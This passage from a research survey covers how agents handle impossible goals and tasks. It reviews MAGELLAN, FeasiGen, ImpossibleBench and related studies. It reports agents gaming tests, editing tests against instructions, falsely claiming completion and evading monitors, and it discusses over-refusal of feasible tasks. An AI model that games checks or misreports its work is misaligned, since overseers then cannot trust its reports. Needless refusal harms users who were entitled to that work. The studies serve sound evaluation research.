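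With many goals, an agent can't measure progress on each one separately, so some methods measure it for groups of goals defined by an expert. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) counts CURIOUS, a 2019 method by Colas and others, among these. MAGELLAN's own method trains a language model to predict the agent's success rate from a description of the goal and the starting scene, so the result of one attempt also changes the predictions for similar goals. It then compares the current prediction with one from an older saved copy of the model. A larger difference in either direction gives the goal more practice, including when the agent is forgetting how to reach it. MAGELLAN measures changes over many episodes, whereas Yang and colleagues drop a goal when its value falls during an episode.

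Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text-based world in which an agent picks up objects and combines them. Growing a lion, for example, first requires water to grow plants, so the goal is impossible if the scene contains no water. The world has about 20 million combinations of instructions and scenes, and most are impossible. The main experiment used 25,000 of them in the following proportions.

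| Type of goal | Share | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | 20,000 |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 4,000 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 800 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 175 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 25 |

The agent trained for 500,000 episodes. If it had chosen goals uniformly at random, it would have tried each one about 20 times and spent only about 500 episodes on carnivores. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups that reached a success rate of at least 90% on every type of possible goal. Random selection and a method that tracked progress separately for each goal both fell short.

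A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN, but it had information that an agent normally lacks, because the researchers had put all the impossible goals into one group. It explored by choosing among five groups at random, so only a fifth of its exploratory choices went to impossible goals, compared with four fifths for MAGELLAN. Gaven and colleagues say that the method would have failed completely if the groups had mixed possible and impossible goals.

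On goals that were not in training, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates had an average error of 0.01 for picking up objects, 0.05 for plants, 0.08 for herbivores and 0.30 for carnivores. The method that tracked each goal separately predicted zero for every new goal, which gave an error of 0.98 for picking up objects. Its error for carnivores was 0.00, but only because its agent had never learned to grow them. A prediction of zero can therefore match an agent's current success rate even when the goal is possible.

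After training, MAGELLAN's language model grouped similar goals together and separated impossible goals by what made them impossible. But it placed a few carnivore goals among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered them. This mistake is easy to make in Little-Zoo. Until the agent first grows a carnivore, it fails every carnivore goal and every impossible goal, even if it has mastered everything else. The impossible goals outnumber the carnivore goals 800 to 1, so classifying all of them as impossible would be right 99.9% of the time but wrong for every carnivore goal.

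MAGELLAN reduces this risk by continuing to choose some goals at random. The share of random choices falls from 100% at the start of training to 20%, and 80% of those choices are impossible goals. So even late in training, the agent spends about 16% of its episodes on impossible goals to keep trying possible ones that have shown no progress.

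## Language-model agents and tasks built to be impossible

MAGELLAN could keep trying impossible goals because the designers of Little-Zoo included them. Language-model agents often train on data without any impossible goals. These agents are large language models that act by clicking on web pages, running commands or calling tools, such as a search or payment function.

Writing training tasks by hand is slow, so some researchers generate them from what an agent has already done. NNetNav, which Murty and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets an agent explore a website and then uses a language model to write an instruction that matches the agent's actions, which is a form of hindsight relabeling. If the agent reached a shop's returns page, the instruction might be "find the returns policy". The method can't produce the instruction "cancel an order that has already arrived" if the shop doesn't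 allow it, because no run can achieve it.

OS-Genesis, which Sun and colleagues introduced the same year, has an agent click through apps, then uses a language model to infer larger tasks from the changes on the screen. An agent then attempts these tasks, some of which could be impossible. But the method scores each attempt by how complete and coherent it is, so an impossible task can get the same low score as a possible task done badly. Neither method deliberately adds impossible tasks.

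Written instructions can also misdescribe what happened, which a robot's recorded positions usually don't. If a run ends with an item in the shopping basket and the model writes the instruction "buy the item" for it, the data wrongly show a completed purchase.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* that most benchmarks for these agents also assume every task is solvable, so they don't penalize an agent that never refuses. The remedy is to build impossible tasks. In theory, correctly labeled examples of both possible and impossible goals make detection achievable for any countable collection, but only if every impossible goal eventually appears among the examples.

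### Removing the tools that every success used

FeasiGen, a method by Cheng and colleagues, turns solvable tasks into impossible ones. Each task comes with a fixed list of tools. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt each task, and the method records which tools each successful run used. It then removes the tools that every successful run used.

Suppose the task is to book and pay for a flight. One run uses search, booking and payment, another also checks a calendar, and a third skips the search. All three use booking and payment, so FeasiGen removes both. It produced 1,036 altered tasks from 2,327 originals in four benchmarks.

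Removing the tools that all three models used in their successful runs doesn't prove that the altered task is impossible. If the task needs a tool, every successful run uses it, so FeasiGen always removes it and the task becomes impossible. But the shared tools may all be ones that the models merely preferred. If one in five successful runs would take a route that avoids them, there is a 51% chance that three independent runs would all miss that route. Models with similar training probably prefer similar routes, which makes a miss more likely.

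Two people checked 283 of the altered tasks to judge whether any remaining tool could do the job. They confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a substitute was left, such as a search engine after the removal of a dictionary. In two others, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. The remaining five had no clear explanation.

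With a fixed list of tools, such a check resembles the proof from nine transitions, in which the robot tried every action in every place it could reach. The annotators relied on judgment instead of trying every combination of tools, so their check is strong evidence but not a proof. Cheng and colleagues limit their method to fixed lists because an agent that can search for new tools may find one that lets it complete the task.

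Some of the tasks are also possible but forbidden. The instructions tell the agent not to replace a missing tool with its own knowledge, but a language model can define a word without a dictionary. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model had continued, and in 91 of them the model answered directly without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorized answers from public benchmarks. They also report how many altered tasks each model completed correctly, but each count equals the number of tasks on which that model failed to stop, so the counts don't show how many answers were right.

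### How often the agents stopped

Cheng and colleagues told each model to first judge whether the available tools were sufficient, and to stop if they weren't. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Stopped on altered tasks | Completed original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.3% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.1% | 59.2% |
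| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.4% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 42.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.1% | 57.9% |

The two models that stopped most often also completed the fewest original tasks. Cheng and colleagues take GPT-5.5's result as a sign that it is better at telling solvable tasks from infeasible ones, but it could also be more likely to refuse in general. The reported results can't distinguish these explanations because the paper counts needless refusals with all other failures and gives no separate rate for refusing feasible tasks.

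Their combined score, which credits both correct stops and completed tasks, can also reward an agent for refusing indiscriminately. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, has 107 altered tasks and 165 original ones, so an agent that refused everything would score 107/272, or 39.3%. The best of the nine models scored 37.1%.

Dividing the work between two models raised the stopping rate. When Qwen3.5-122B planned the task and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out, the pair continued on only 2.6% of altered tasks, compared with 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes a missing tool before the agent starts. But they tested the pairs only on altered tasks, so the pair may also refuse many possible ones. The human check implies that about 5% of the altered tasks are still possible. A perfect agent would continue on those, so a rate of 2.6% suggests that the pair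 refused some of them.

Stopping early saves tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A model used between 2.3 and 5 times as many when it continued as when it stopped.

### Recognizing a blocker and acting on it

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) test agents on both feasible tasks and blocked versions of them. They define feasibility as a property of the task and its environment, regardless of whether a particular agent succeeds. An agent can therefore be right to attempt a task and still fail at it, like the robot that gets lost on the way to shelf B.

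The blocked tasks are of three types. An infeasible task lacks something necessary, as when the agent has to recover eleven records but only five ever existed. An ambiguous task has conflicting or incomplete requirements. A trap looks normal until the agent starts work and finds, for example, that an order belongs to a different customer. The ambiguous tasks are often not strictly impossible, since an agent could carry out one reading of the request.

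Chen and colleagues separate three abilities:

- *Knowing* is judging correctly whether the task is feasible.
- *Acting* is doing what that judgment calls for, which means proceeding on a feasible task and stopping on a blocked one.
- *Holding* is keeping a correct judgment when someone questions it, while remaining willing to revise a wrong one.

The main score on blocked tasks requires the agent to identify the blocker, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. In a first test with GPT-5.5 on command-line tasks, the agent identified the blocker in 54 of 64 cases (84.4%) but met all the requirements in only 26 (40.6%). A classifier that measured only recognition would have missed the 28 cases in which the agent identified the blocker but failed another requirement.

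The agent itself also has to decide to abandon the task. In one setup, the harness, the software around the model, wrote the abandonment notice automatically. Simply checking for the notice would have credited the agent on 53 of 64 tasks, although it had written none of those notices.

To measure holding, Chen and colleagues asked the agent once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. In simulated retail tasks, with a harness they had already improved, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments about feasibility and abandoned 2.5% of its correct ones. The question improved its judgments overall, but also made it refuse 3.5% of the feasible tasks it had previously judged correctly.

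### Tests that contradict the task

An agent that loses its tools may still find another way to complete a task, but no agent can satisfy contradictory requirements. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks and changes the automatic tests that check the solution. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so a test might require 5 where the instructions require the function to return 4. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5 for the same input. In both versions, no program can follow the instructions and pass all the tests.

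A language model wrote the changes, and some failed to create a contradiction. So for tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, Zhong and colleagues ran the original correct solution and an unchanged program against the new tests and discarded any task that either passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. They couldn't check the 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, because they had no standard solutions for them.

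Agents can still reach the condition "all tests pass" by cheating. Some edited the tests, though the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or made a value compare as equal to anything. Any agent that passes one of these tasks has therefore gamed the tests.

GPT-5 gamed the tests on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Agents gamed the tests more often when the original task was easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the behavior.

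On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 gamed the tests 92% of the time under loose instructions but only 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also let the agent end the task by asking for human help. This cut the rate of gaming from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Many of the passes by GPT-5 and o3 thus came from agents that would have stopped if given the option.

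These models are more than a year old. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, gives figures for two models from 2026. The tasks are Anthropic's own, so the rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench.

| Model | Impossible tasks | Gamed without a warning | Gamed when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
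| Claude Opus 4.6 | using a computer's screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | using a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The warning worked better on the newer model. For Claude Opus 4.6 on screen tasks, the rate was higher with the warning than without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a still later model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

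### When "achieved" is false

For a language-model agent, a passing test may be a false arrival, like the faulty sensor's reports from the locked room.

Suppose 40 of every 100 programming tasks are impossible, as in the warehouse. If an agent solves 80% of the possible ones and games 54% of the impossible ones, it passes about 70 tasks, although only 60 are possible. About 31% of its passes are false. Training on these false passes as successes would reward the gaming and teach the agent that impossible tasks of this kind are possible.

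A second model can check the record of each run for gaming. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where tasks involve many files. One monitor accepted an agent's explanation that it had kept the wrong behavior for compatibility with older software. In the example, if a monitor caught 42–65% of the false passes and raised no false alarms, 14–21% of the accepted passes would still be false.

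*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect gaming on LiveCodeBench problems: a language-model judge, extra tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, the gaming rate fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

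Tasks built to be impossible can help even if nobody trains on them. Every pass on these tasks is false, so the pass rate measures how often the agent's success signal is wrong on them. A designer could use that rate to correct estimates from ordinary tasks, provided the built tasks resemble the impossible ones that users propose.

A genuine pass can also be misleading about what an agent can do. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes the coding company Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software bugs. In 63% of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had found the existing fix in the project's history or online instead of working it out. Those runs did fix the bugs, but the same agent might fail at a similar bug that nobody has fixed before.

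### From one kind of impossibility to another

An agent that learns to stop when a payment tool is missing may still continue when two requirements conflict. FeasiGen and ImpossibleBench tested models on impossible tasks but did not train them on those tasks. Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether improvement on one kind of impossible task carries over to another. They left the model unchanged and searched automatically for better harnesses, including new prompts and stopping rules.

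One search rewarded only correct behavior on blocked tasks. On the command-line tasks used for the search, the main score rose from 45.3% to 93.8%, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure it on new blocked command-line tasks. On the retail tasks used for the search, the score rose from 42.2% to 60.9%. On 32 new blocked retail tasks, it stayed at 25%, while the number of feasible tasks solved fell from 19 of 32 to 9.

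A separate search also rewarded solving feasible tasks. The harness it selected solved 19 of the 32 new feasible tasks and refused none. On the new blocked tasks, it scored 10 of 32, only two more than the original harness, a difference that could be chance with one run per task. Neither search helped with new traps, although both had included other retail traps. The original harness and both selected ones failed all 11, even when Chen and colleagues didn't require the correct reason for stopping.

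OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from penalizing cheating across many tasks during training. OpenAI then tested whether the effect extended to an unfamiliar shortcut in extremely hard or impossible security problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, took the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra took it in none. In a simpler test with a broken search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

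The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. OpenAI also cautions that a rate of zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks. An agent can also avoid shortcuts without recognizing that a task is impossible. Astra solved only 1.3% of the security problems, and an agent can fail honestly at the rest without knowing which were solvable.
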